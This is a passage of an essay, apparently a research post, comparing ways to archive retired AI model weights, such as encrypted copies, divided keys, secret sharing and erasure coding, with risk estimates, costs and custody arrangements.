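Dividing the key solves much of this. The shares provide redundancy without anybody holding a second copy of the key. A custodian can audit a share by checking it against a published hash, which is safe to publish because a random 32-byte share has too many possible values for anyone to guess. If the custodian has miscopied one of the share's 64 characters, a computer can find the error by trying the 960 possible corrections. The other custodians can use masked messages to rebuild a lost share, as they can for a share of the weights. Renewing all five shares takes 20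 messages totaling 640 bytes, whereas renewing the shares of a 2 TB model takes 40 TB of messages. An archive could therefore renew the shares of its key every year and again after any suspected break-in.

The argument about leaks is harder to answer. If a thief collects three shares between two renewals, he has the key for good, and the archive can't take back any ciphertext he has copied. A key is also much easier to smuggle out than a model. Under the strictest limit on outgoing data that RAND gives as an example, copying a 2 TB model would take a century, but copying a 32-byte key would take a twentieth of a second. An employee could also photograph a share or write it on paper.

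Maniatis and colleagues are therefore right that the key becomes what must be preserved, but a key is far easier to preserve than 2 TB of secret weights. Whether that is enough depends on how well people look after small secrets, and two real cases provide some evidence.

### The cryptographers who could not count their votes

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for academic cryptographers, held an election with an online voting system called Helios. IACR (2025) explained that three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result so that no two could collude to read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his private key, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could obtain the result, so the association declared the election void and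 called a new one.

The security expert Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identified the trustee as Moti Yung. Yung co-wrote the 1995 paper that showed how custodians can renew their shares of a secret, so the problem was a threshold that allowed for no mistakes rather than a lack of expertise. With a 5% chance of loss per trustee, a 3-of-3 key has a 14.3% chance of becoming unusable, nearly three times the risk of giving the whole key to one person.

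IACR decided to move to a 2-of-3 key and give all trustees a written procedure. On the same assumption, the 2-of-3 key cuts the risk of losing the key to 0.725%, but it also lets two trustees collude to read the votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A reader of Schneier's article proposed a 3-of-5 key instead, which would survive the loss of two shares and still stop any two trustees from reading the votes.

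Cryptographers can rerun an election, but an archive that has lost its key can't recover the weights. The case also suggests that a 5% chance of losing a share over several decades may be too optimistic, since this share was lost during a single election. If each custodian had a 20% chance of losing its share over 30 years, a 3-of-5 key would have a 5.8% chance of being lost, which is worse than the risk for one unencrypted copy in the running example. If the custodians checked their shares every year and immediately replaced any that were missing, the 30-year risk would fall to about 0.012%, because the key would be lost only if three shares disappeared in the same year.

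### The custodians of the internet's root key

A working example of such checks comes from the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged address. Each signature depends on one at a higher level, and the chain ends at a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages this key under a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

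PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) describes a backup arrangement that closely resembles an encrypted archive with a divided key. PTI encrypts the root key with a second key and stores two backup copies at each of its secure facilities. It divides the second key among seven people, any five of whom can rebuild it. The seven must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which also helps run the root zone.

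A different group controls everyday use of the root key, which is held in sealed devices that can sign data without revealing the key. Three of seven officers have to be present to activate a device. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) reported 21 custodians, made up of 14 officers and seven holders of recovery shares. The officers met about once a quarter. A second facility across the country had duplicates, and each facility had a spare device.

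An archive of weights could copy several of PTI's rules. Every year, each holder of a recovery share must prove they still have it. When PTI distributes temporary shares, no single courier may carry enough to rebuild the key. All the officers' smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy. Security depends on who has the cards, and the shared PIN presumably prevents an officer from locking the system by forgetting a number.

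PTI must also have an emergency procedure for when too few custodians can attend. A share in a distant safe may be intact but out of reach. ICANN says the Covid-19 pandemic forced its key ceremonies to rely on remote attendance for a time.

An archive should not copy the 5-of-7 threshold, though. With a 5% risk of losing each share, the chance of losing a 5-of-7 key is 0.376%, more than three times the chance for 3-of-5. PTI can accept this risk because it can replace a lost root key with a new one, and it replaces root keys even without an emergency. ICANN says that an upgrade to new security devices made a new root key necessary, and it set October 11, 2026 as the date for relying on that key alone. An archive could not use a new key to open ciphertext that only the old key could open.

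PTI expects to use each root key for about five years and forbids anyone to archive it. Its system is good evidence that outside custodians can look after a divided key under strict rules, but it doesn't show whether one key can last for 30 years. The change of devices also suggests that a share kept only inside a proprietary device may become unusable if the manufacturer stops making compatible ones. Printing the share on durable paper or engraving it on a metal plate avoids this risk because neither needs a device.

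### What happens when a cipher ages

Most archives would encrypt the weights with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Smith and colleagues report that the large cloud companies use it for stored data. According to Smith, researchers have tried to break AES for more than 20 years without publishing a remotely practical attack on any full version. He adds that ciphers become obsolete much less often than secure systems suffer other disasters.

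But it does happen, as it did to an earlier standard called DES, and nobody can currently prove that it won't happen to AES. Such a proof would have to settle P versus NP, one of the hardest open questions in mathematics, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. If the answer is yes, somebody could in principle find a fast way to recover the key of any cipher that uses short keys.

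A thief can copy the ciphertext now and wait for the encryption to be broken, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Nothing the archive later does to its own copies will protect the stolen one.

In the running example, there is a 14.3% chance that a thief takes at least one of the three ciphertext copies. If somebody breaks the cipher while the weights are still sensitive, this becomes the chance of theft. Secret sharing with five custodians and a threshold of three has a 0.116% chance of theft, whether or not the cipher is broken. The encrypted archive is safer from theft only if the chance of such a break is below about 0.7%. Whether AES meets that standard over 40 years is debatable, but it almost certainly does for a model that will be harmless in five years.

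Quantum computers are the best-known threat to today's cryptography, but some methods are much more vulnerable to them than others. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two common ways to exchange keys over the internet. The best known general attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, still far too many for any foreseeable machine.

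The US National Security Agency's advice reflects this difference. CNSA 2.0, its 2022 list of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, replaced RSA and Diffie-Hellman but kept AES, with 256-bit keys for information at every level of classification. The 32-byte key in this design is 256 bits long. The archive should also avoid protecting that key with anything weaker. If the developer sent the shares to custodians over connections secured only by RSA or Diffie-Hellman, a thief could record the traffic and recover the shares later with a quantum computer. Sending the shares by courier would avoid this danger.

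### Re-encrypting a few terabytes takes hours

If researchers found a weakness in AES, an archive would want to re-encrypt everything quickly, but a large archive may be unable to. Smith and colleagues estimated how long three existing archives would take just to read their data. They said that writing and verifying the new ciphertext would at least double the time, and that continuing to serve users could easily double it again. The last column of the table applies both doublings. The figures for the model are based on an assumed speed of 1 GB per second.

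| Archive | Size | Time to read | Time to re-encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 80,000 TB | 6.75 months | 27 months |
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | 37,900 TB | 10.35 months | 41 months |
| CERN | 230,000 TB | 8.3 months | 33 months |
| One copy of a model | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |

During those months or years, the data that an archive had not yet re-encrypted would remain vulnerable. An archive with 50 models of 2 TB each could re-encrypt one copy of each in less than five days. Gathering the key custodians would probably take longer than the re-encryption.

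Re-encryption has its own risk, because someone has to rebuild the old key and decrypt the weights on one machine. If this carries a 0.1% chance of theft, the illustrative figure for opening a vault, the risk from one re-encryption is about six times the 0.017% risk over the archive's whole life. The custodians can avoid this risk by encrypting the existing ciphertext again with a new cipher and a second key. This doesn't expose the weights, but reading them later will require both keys.

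### Why two ciphers are better than one

An archive can add the second layer at deposit, before any problem arises. The developer encrypts the weights with AES, then encrypts the result with a cipher of a different design, such as ChaCha20, using a separate random key. A thief with the ciphertext has to break both ciphers. Smith and colleagues describe a system, ArchiveSafeLT, that protects its data with such layers.

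Suppose, for illustration, that each cipher has a 1% chance of failing while the weights are sensitive. With one cipher, the risk that a thief gets the weights by breaking it is 1% of 14.3%, or about 0.14%. With two layered ciphers, if they fail independently, the risk is about 0.0014%. For a few terabytes, the second layer adds about an hour of computing and 32 bytes of key, so there is little reason to leave it out. It has to be in place before a theft, because the archive can't add a layer to a stolen copy.

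Smith and colleagues cite a proof that layered ciphers can be at least as secure as the strongest of them, but warn that a subtle design mistake can make the stack insecure. Using one key for both layers would be such a mistake, because an attacker who recovered the key from the weaker cipher could decrypt the stronger layer too. The two layers may also share a weakness outside the ciphers, such as a random number generator that produces predictable keys.

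The archive should divide both keys together, as a single 64-byte secret. If it gave each key to a separate group of five custodians, it would lose the weights whenever either group lost three shares, and the total risk of loss would nearly double, from 0.128% to 0.24%.

### Krawczyk's short shares

Full copies of the ciphertext take up 6 TB, and a thief who steals one copy gets the entire ciphertext. In 1993 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, who later co-wrote the 1995 paper on renewing shares, combined encryption with erasure coding to avoid both problems. His scheme has four steps.

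1. The dealer picks a random key and encrypts the file.
2. The dealer cuts the ciphertext into erasure-coded fragments.
3. The dealer divides the key with Shamir's scheme, using the same threshold.
4. Each custodian receives one fragment of the ciphertext and one share of the key.

In a toy version that reuses the earlier examples, the weights are the eight bits 10110110 and the key is the number 11. Suppose the cipher turns this key into the bits 01101100. Writing a 1 where these bits differ from the weights and a 0 where they match gives the ciphertext 11011010. A 2-of-3 code cuts the ciphertext into two halves and a parity fragment, and Shamir's scheme turns the key into the shares 16, 4 and 9.

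| Custodian | Fragment of the ciphertext | Share of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101 | 16 |
| 2 | 1010 | 4 |
| 3 | 0111 (parity) | 9 |

If custodian 1 loses everything, the other two compare 1010 with 0111 to recover 1101. Their shares, 4 and 9, give the key 11. The cipher turns this key into 01101100 again, which they compare with the ciphertext to recover the weights. A thief who robs only custodian 1 gets half of the ciphertext and a share that fits every possible key equally well.

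With a 2 TB model and a threshold of three out of five, each custodian holds 667 GB of ciphertext and a 32-byte share of the key. The total is 3.3 TB, a third of the storage required to split the weights themselves with Shamir's scheme. The chances of loss and of complete theft are both 0.116%, the same as when the weights are split.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a share must be as large as the secret, because that proof applies to thieves with unlimited computing power. If somebody breaks the cipher, each stolen fragment can reveal as much as an ordinary erasure-coded fragment, which is up to a third of the weights.

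| 3-of-5 key or code | Total storage | Complete theft if the cipher holds | Complete theft if the cipher breaks | What one stolen holding reveals if the cipher breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ciphertext copies, separate key custodians | 6 TB | 0.017% | 14.3% | everything |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 3.3 TB | 0.116% | 0.116% | up to a third |
| Shamir's scheme | 10 TB | 0.116% | 0.116% | nothing |

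An archive could also give the fragments to five custodians and the key shares to five others. The chance of complete theft would then be about one in 750,000 if the cipher held and 0.116% if it broke. This protects the weights better than either design alone, but it takes ten custodians and has a 0.23% chance of loss.

### AONT-RS hides the key in the data

AONT-RS goes further and needs no key custodians. The name combines "all-or-nothing transform" with Reed-Solomon, a family of erasure codes. Smith and colleagues report that the storage company Cleversafe used it in a commercial product that IBM later acquired, and that every other commercial archive system they knew of simply used AES.

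1. The software picks a random key and cuts the data into equal blocks.
2. It encrypts each block by combining it with a stream of bits made from the key and the block's position.
3. It hashes all of the encrypted blocks together.
4. It combines the key with this hash and adds the result as one last block.
5. It applies an erasure code to the whole package and sends each fragment to a different site.

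In symbols, if *mᵢ* is a block of data, *k* the key and *h* the hash function, the encrypted blocks are

cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ Encₖ(i + 1)

and the last block is

cₛ₊₁ = k ⊕ h(c₁, …, cₛ)

where ⊕ means writing a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. Suppose the key is 0110 and the hash of the encrypted blocks is 1011. The last block is then 1101. Anyone who has all the encrypted blocks can compute 1011 again, compare it with 1101 and recover the key. Anyone who is missing a block can't compute the hash, so the last block is no use to them.

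For a 2 TB model and a 3-of-5 code, the storage is again 3.3 TB, and the chances of loss and complete theft are each 0.116%. The archive has no separate key to lose, so it avoids the kind of accident that spoiled the cryptographers' election. But Smith and colleagues warn that if somebody breaks either the cipher or the hash function, an attacker can recover data from even one fragment. With three raw slices, that would be up to a third of the weights. A broken hash alone would presumably help only a thief whose fragment included the last block, since no other block contains the key.

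Krawczyk's scheme seems the better choice for an archive that has to resist a patient thief. The custodians can renew their key shares every year by exchanging a few hundred bytes, so a thief who robs three of them in three different decades gets the full ciphertext but no key. With AONT-RS, fragments stolen decades apart can still be combined to recover the model. To make stolen fragments useless, the custodians would have to rebuild the model, encrypt it with a new key and replace every fragment.

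AONT-RS also magnifies undetected damage. A single wrong bit anywhere in the ciphertext changes the hash, which gives the wrong key, and the entire model decrypts to noise. With ordinary encryption of this type, the same error would change one bit of one weight. Reference hashes for the fragments are useful with any erasure code, but this makes them essential with AONT-RS.

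## What does each arrangement cost, and when is it worth choosing?

Storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing, but guarding and checking them can be expensive, so an archive's budget depends mainly on how many secure sites it needs. The table lists the designs from the earlier sections, assuming the same illustrative 5% risk of loss and 5% risk of theft at every site.

| Arrangement | Storage | Loss | Theft | What one robbed site reveals | Audit and repair | Whom the owner must trust |
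|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2 TB | 5% | 5% | everything | a hash finds damage, but no other copy can repair it | the one custodian |
| Three full copies | 6 TB | 0.0125% | 14.3% | everything | a hash finds damage, and another site sends good blocks | all three custodians |
| Five full copies | 10 TB | about 0.00003% | 22.6% | everything | as for three copies | all five custodians |
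| 3-of-5 fragments | 3.3 TB | 0.116% | 0.116% | up to a third of the weights | each fragment has its own hash, and three others can rebuild it | every custodian with a third, and no three to collude |
| 3-of-5 shares | 10 TB | 0.116% | 0.116% | nothing | each share has its own hash, and masked messages can rebuild it | no three custodians to collude |
| Three encrypted copies, 3-of-5 key | 6 TB | 0.128% | 0.017% | nothing while the cipher holds | copies repair each other, and key custodians check their shares separately | no three key custodians to collude, and the cipher |

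The theft column gives the chance that a thief gets the complete weights. When the weights are stored as fragments, the chance that a thief gets at least part of them is 22.6%.

### Storage is cheap and guards are not

*Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists Deep Archive, AWS's cheapest cloud storage, at $1 per terabyte per month. At that price, storing a 2 TB set of weights costs $24 a year. Five full copies or five shares take up 10 TB and cost $120 a year. Retrieval takes 12 to 48 hours, which matters little for a model that nobody is using.

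Tape is also cheap. Backupworks' *Tape Media* lists a 30 TB cartridge, enough for 15 such models, at $267. Williams, in *Tape storage is not dead yet*, quoted $315 and thought that price weakened tape's strongest selling point. It may for a company that buys thousands of cartridges, but an archive of weights needs only one per site. It also needs a tape drive, and these cartridges work only in drives of the same generation. At the drive's top speed of 400 MB per second, reading 2 TB takes about 83 minutes.

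AWS designs its archive storage for 99.999999999% durability and spreads the data over physically separate sites within a region. Altman and Landau complain that cloud companies seldom explain or clearly define such figures. They also list billing errors among the events that can make an archive lose a whole copy. For an archive that costs $2 a month, an expired payment card may be a bigger threat to the weights than a failed disk.

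No developer or archive appears to have published what it spends on guarding retired weights, so these staff costs are illustrative. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is work for about five people, allowing for holidays. At $80,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year. RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people for its second-highest security level. At $200,000 each, that team would cost $20 million a year.

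| Arrangement | Cloud storage per year | Guarded sites | One guard post per site, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | $24 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Three full copies | $72 | 3 | $1.2 million |
| Five full copies | $120 | 5 | $2 million |
| 3-of-5 fragments | $40 | 5 | $2 million |
| 3-of-5 shares | $120 | 5 | $2 million |
| Three encrypted copies, 3-of-5 key | $72 | none, but five safes | none |

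A large developer already guards its current models, so keeping one old model in the same building adds little to its costs. An outside custodian might have to pay for everything.

The encrypted design can do without guards because even if thieves were certain to get the ciphertext, the chance of them stealing the weights would be only 0.116%, the same as for 3-of-5 shares. But saving money on guards means relying on the cipher, and if it were broken, thieves who had the ciphertext could read the weights.

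Audits cost much less than guards. If opening a vault takes two people half a day, at $100 an hour each, checking three copies once a year costs $2,400. Altman and Landau recommend checking encryption keys at least once a month. If this takes each of five custodians half an hour a month, it costs $3,000 a year at the same rate.

They also recommend keeping at least four copies of the key. Four copies of the whole key would be a poor choice for private weights, because a thief would need only one of them and one copy of the ciphertext. The chance of theft would be 2.6%, compared with 0.054% for a 3-of-7 key, which is about as safe from loss.

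The software that runs the model needs checks too. Altman and Landau suggest treating the programs that can read a format as if they were copies of a document. An archive would keep three independent programs and test them every year and before each planned change of operating system. Staff can run these tests on a small open-weight model in the same format, so the vault holding the private weights can stay closed.

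### A rule for adding copies

Leaving money aside, an extra copy is worth adding if

(drop in chance of loss) × (harm of loss) > (rise in chance of theft) × (harm of theft)

Going from one full copy to three lowers the chance of loss by 4.99 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 9.26 points, so it is worth doing if loss is more than 1.9 times as bad as theft. Going from three to five is worthwhile only if loss is more than about 670 times as bad. But the figure of 1.9 is misleading because it combines the second and third copies, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the second.

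| Change in full copies | Drop in loss (percentage points) | Rise in theft (percentage points) | Worthwhile if loss is at least this many times as bad as theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to one | 95 | 5 | 1/19 |
| One to two | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Two to three | 0.24 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Three to four | 0.012 | 4.3 | 361 |
| Four to five | 0.0006 | 4.1 | 6,859 |

Each additional copy is 19 times as hard to justify as the one before, because a custodian is 19 times as likely to keep its copy as to lose it. An owner who thinks loss is five times as bad as theft should therefore stop at two copies, even though three would also seem justified if compared directly with one.

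The first row covers deletion. If theft is more than 19 times as bad as loss, the owner should keep no copy, which is Haggstrom's position on a sufficiently dangerous model. Encrypting three copies with a 3-of-5 key raises this threshold to about 6,000. If there is a 1% chance that somebody breaks the cipher while the model is still dangerous, the threshold falls to about 630.

When the harms are modest, the cost of guards can determine whether a second copy is worthwhile. Suppose losing a model would do $200 million of harm and its theft would do $100 million. A second full copy then reduces the expected harm from loss by $9.5 million and increases the expected harm from theft by $4.75 million. The net gain of $4.75 million is well below the $12 million that one guard post would cost over 30 years.

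The same rule applies to whole designs. The encrypted design and 3-of-5 shares both protect better against loss and theft than one or two full copies do. Three full copies are better than the encrypted design only if loss is at least 123 times as bad as theft, and better than the shares only if it is at least 137 times as bad.

These results assume that the more complicated designs work. If there is a 1% chance that a software fault or a mishandled key makes the weights unrecoverable, three plain copies are better once loss is about 13 times as bad as theft. An owner who worries mainly about loss therefore has good reason to prefer plain copies until someone has rehearsed a full recovery with the more complicated design.

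### How bad would a loss be?

Applying the rule requires estimating both harms, and the harm of loss varies greatly between models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most-used language models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. GPT-4 accounted for 2,480 of the mentions. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years.

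A developer may still have the weights of a model it has retired, but if every copy is lost, nobody can ever rerun the studies that used that model. Losing GPT-4 would affect far more research than losing a model that few people used. Wolfrath and colleagues also point out that repeating a study takes the original prompts and settings, so an archive should invite researchers to deposit those too. Even with those deposits, a vault would be of no use to researchers if it never let anybody run the model.

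The developer bears only part of the harm if a model's weights are lost or stolen. A theft would hurt it commercially, but the public would suffer much of the harm if the thief used the model as a weapon, and researchers and users would suffer much of the harm from a loss. A developer that considers only its own interests could easily keep too few copies or guard them too lightly.

### What shifts the answer

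A disaster that could destroy every copy hardly changes the rule if its risk is added to the 5% risks, because it is as dangerous to five copies as to one. It matters more if it accounts for part of the 5%. Suppose each copy's 5% risk of loss includes a 1% chance of a shared disaster, while thefts remain independent. Going from one copy to three is then worthwhile if loss is at least 2.3 times as bad as theft, up from 1.9. For going from three to five, loss must be about 1,280 times as bad, up from 670.

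The case for more copies usually strengthens as weights age, because old weights tend to become less sensitive. Suppose, again for illustration, that theft is ten times as bad as loss when the weights are deposited, but the harm of theft halves every two years while the harm of loss stays the same. If the owner reviews the decision regularly, applying the 5% risks to the next 30 years each time, a second full copy becomes worthwhile after about seven years and a third after about 15. For a model with a rare and dangerous skill, even a second full copy might never be worthwhile.

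Harm to the model itself is the hardest to estimate. Haggstrom doesn't try to settle whether an AI can be sentient, but he thinks some precaution is warranted. Suppose an owner considers loss half as bad as theft, setting aside any harm to the model. The owner also sees a 10% chance that permanent loss would wrong the model, and considers that wrong 20 times as bad as the ordinary harm of theft. The expected wrong is then twice the harm of theft, which makes loss 2.5 times as bad as theft overall. That justifies a second full copy but not a third.

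But theft might wrong the model too. A thief could run thousands of copies of it on work it would have refused, or retrain it to stop refusing. If the owner gives this wrong the same probability and weight, theft becomes three times as bad as before, loss is again the lesser harm, and one copy is enough. Concern for the model's welfare therefore supports a design with low risks of both theft and loss more than it supports adding readable copies.

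Anthropic interviews its models when it retires them and preserves the transcripts with the weights. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Future interviews could also cover who should hold the weights and whether the model would prefer deletion to theft. The answers would be weak evidence because training shapes what a model says about itself. Anthropic has also not promised to act on them.

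### Who keeps the weights if the developer fails?

Anthropic has promised to preserve weights for at least as long as the company exists, but that may be shorter than an archive needs to last. If a developer had a half-life of ten years, the longest that Altman and Landau's sources suggest for firms in general, it would have a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years. A leading AI company may last longer than the average firm, and many firms end in a merger rather than a closure. But even if the weights were destroyed in only one in ten cases where a developer ended, the chance of losing them within 30 years would be nearly 9%. Keeping extra copies in the developer's own buildings would not reduce that risk.

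Bankruptcy could also undo an agreement with an outside custodian. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that, under American law, a bankrupt company can reject burdensome contracts and, with some exceptions, transfer valuable ones to somebody else even if the contract forbids it. A custodian could therefore lose its funding or have to take instructions from a buyer.

Another law firm, Baker Donelson, explains that when a bankrupt company rejects an intellectual property licence, the licensee can choose to keep its rights as long as it continues to pay royalties. A developer might therefore do better to give its custodian a licence to keep the weights, with a nominal royalty, than to hire it for storage. A bankruptcy lawyer would need to advise on whether a court would protect a right only to preserve weights in this way. Paying the custodian in advance would also help. At a 3% return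 after inflation, an endowment of $1 million would provide $30,000 a year, enough for storage and key checks but not for a guarded site.

Commercial escrow services already exist for AI systems. An agent holds material and releases it under agreed conditions. Codekeeper, which sells this service, lists bankruptcy, closure and some changes of ownership as standard conditions, and suggests that customers also negotiate release if the developer chooses to withdraw a model. The agent notifies the developer and allows time for a dispute before releasing anything. An archive could copy the notice and the delay, but it should release private weights only to another custodian, rather than to a customer as escrow agents normally do.

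Most recent proposals for outside control of model weights have aims other than archiving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests slowing deployment by having chips encrypt weights during training and letting a central or multilateral body decide who gets the keys. The same kind of body could hold a share of an archive's key. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need open-weight models that they can modify and deploy at will and that no vendor can withdraw. This supports giving a state usable weights, but it also shows why a developer might not want a government as its archivist. Wolfrath and colleagues want researchers to deposit weights in a permanent repository alongside their papers, but only for open-weight models. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a public archive of retired private models.

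A technical standard might let outsiders run an archived model without being able to copy it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, released by the company OPAQUE. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions for using them. When a machine requests the decryption key, a "key broker" sends it a single-use challenge. The machine's processor returns signed evidence of which program is running, and the broker releases the key only if the evidence meets the conditions.

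OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Help Net Security warns that the system can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from the chip. An archive would also need somebody to still be running the broker in 30 years and approving chips that don't exist yet, possibly after the developer has gone.

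The best argument against outside custody is that the developer can't reliably take the weights back. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. If a developer gives a university a readable copy and later finds that the model is dangerous, the developer has to trust the university to delete every copy. Dividing the key makes deletion easier, but the developer still can't prove that no key custodian has kept a duplicate share.

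But outside custody needn't add much risk of theft. Suppose the developer keeps its own full copy, three outside organisations hold the ciphertext, and seven others hold shares of a 3-of-7 key. On the illustrative figures, the chance of loss falls from 5% to less than 0.001%, while that of theft rises only from 5% to 5.05%. A 1% chance that somebody breaks the cipher in time would raise the chance of theft to about 5.2%. By the decision rule, the arrangement is still worthwhile even if theft is 25 times as bad as loss, but a second readable copy would not be.

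If the developer fails, the outside custodians still have everything they need to recover the weights. The developer should agree with them beforehand on who may call the key custodians together, because a bankruptcy court or a buyer may have different priorities. The custodians can leave the model encrypted until they have tested it for dangerous abilities.
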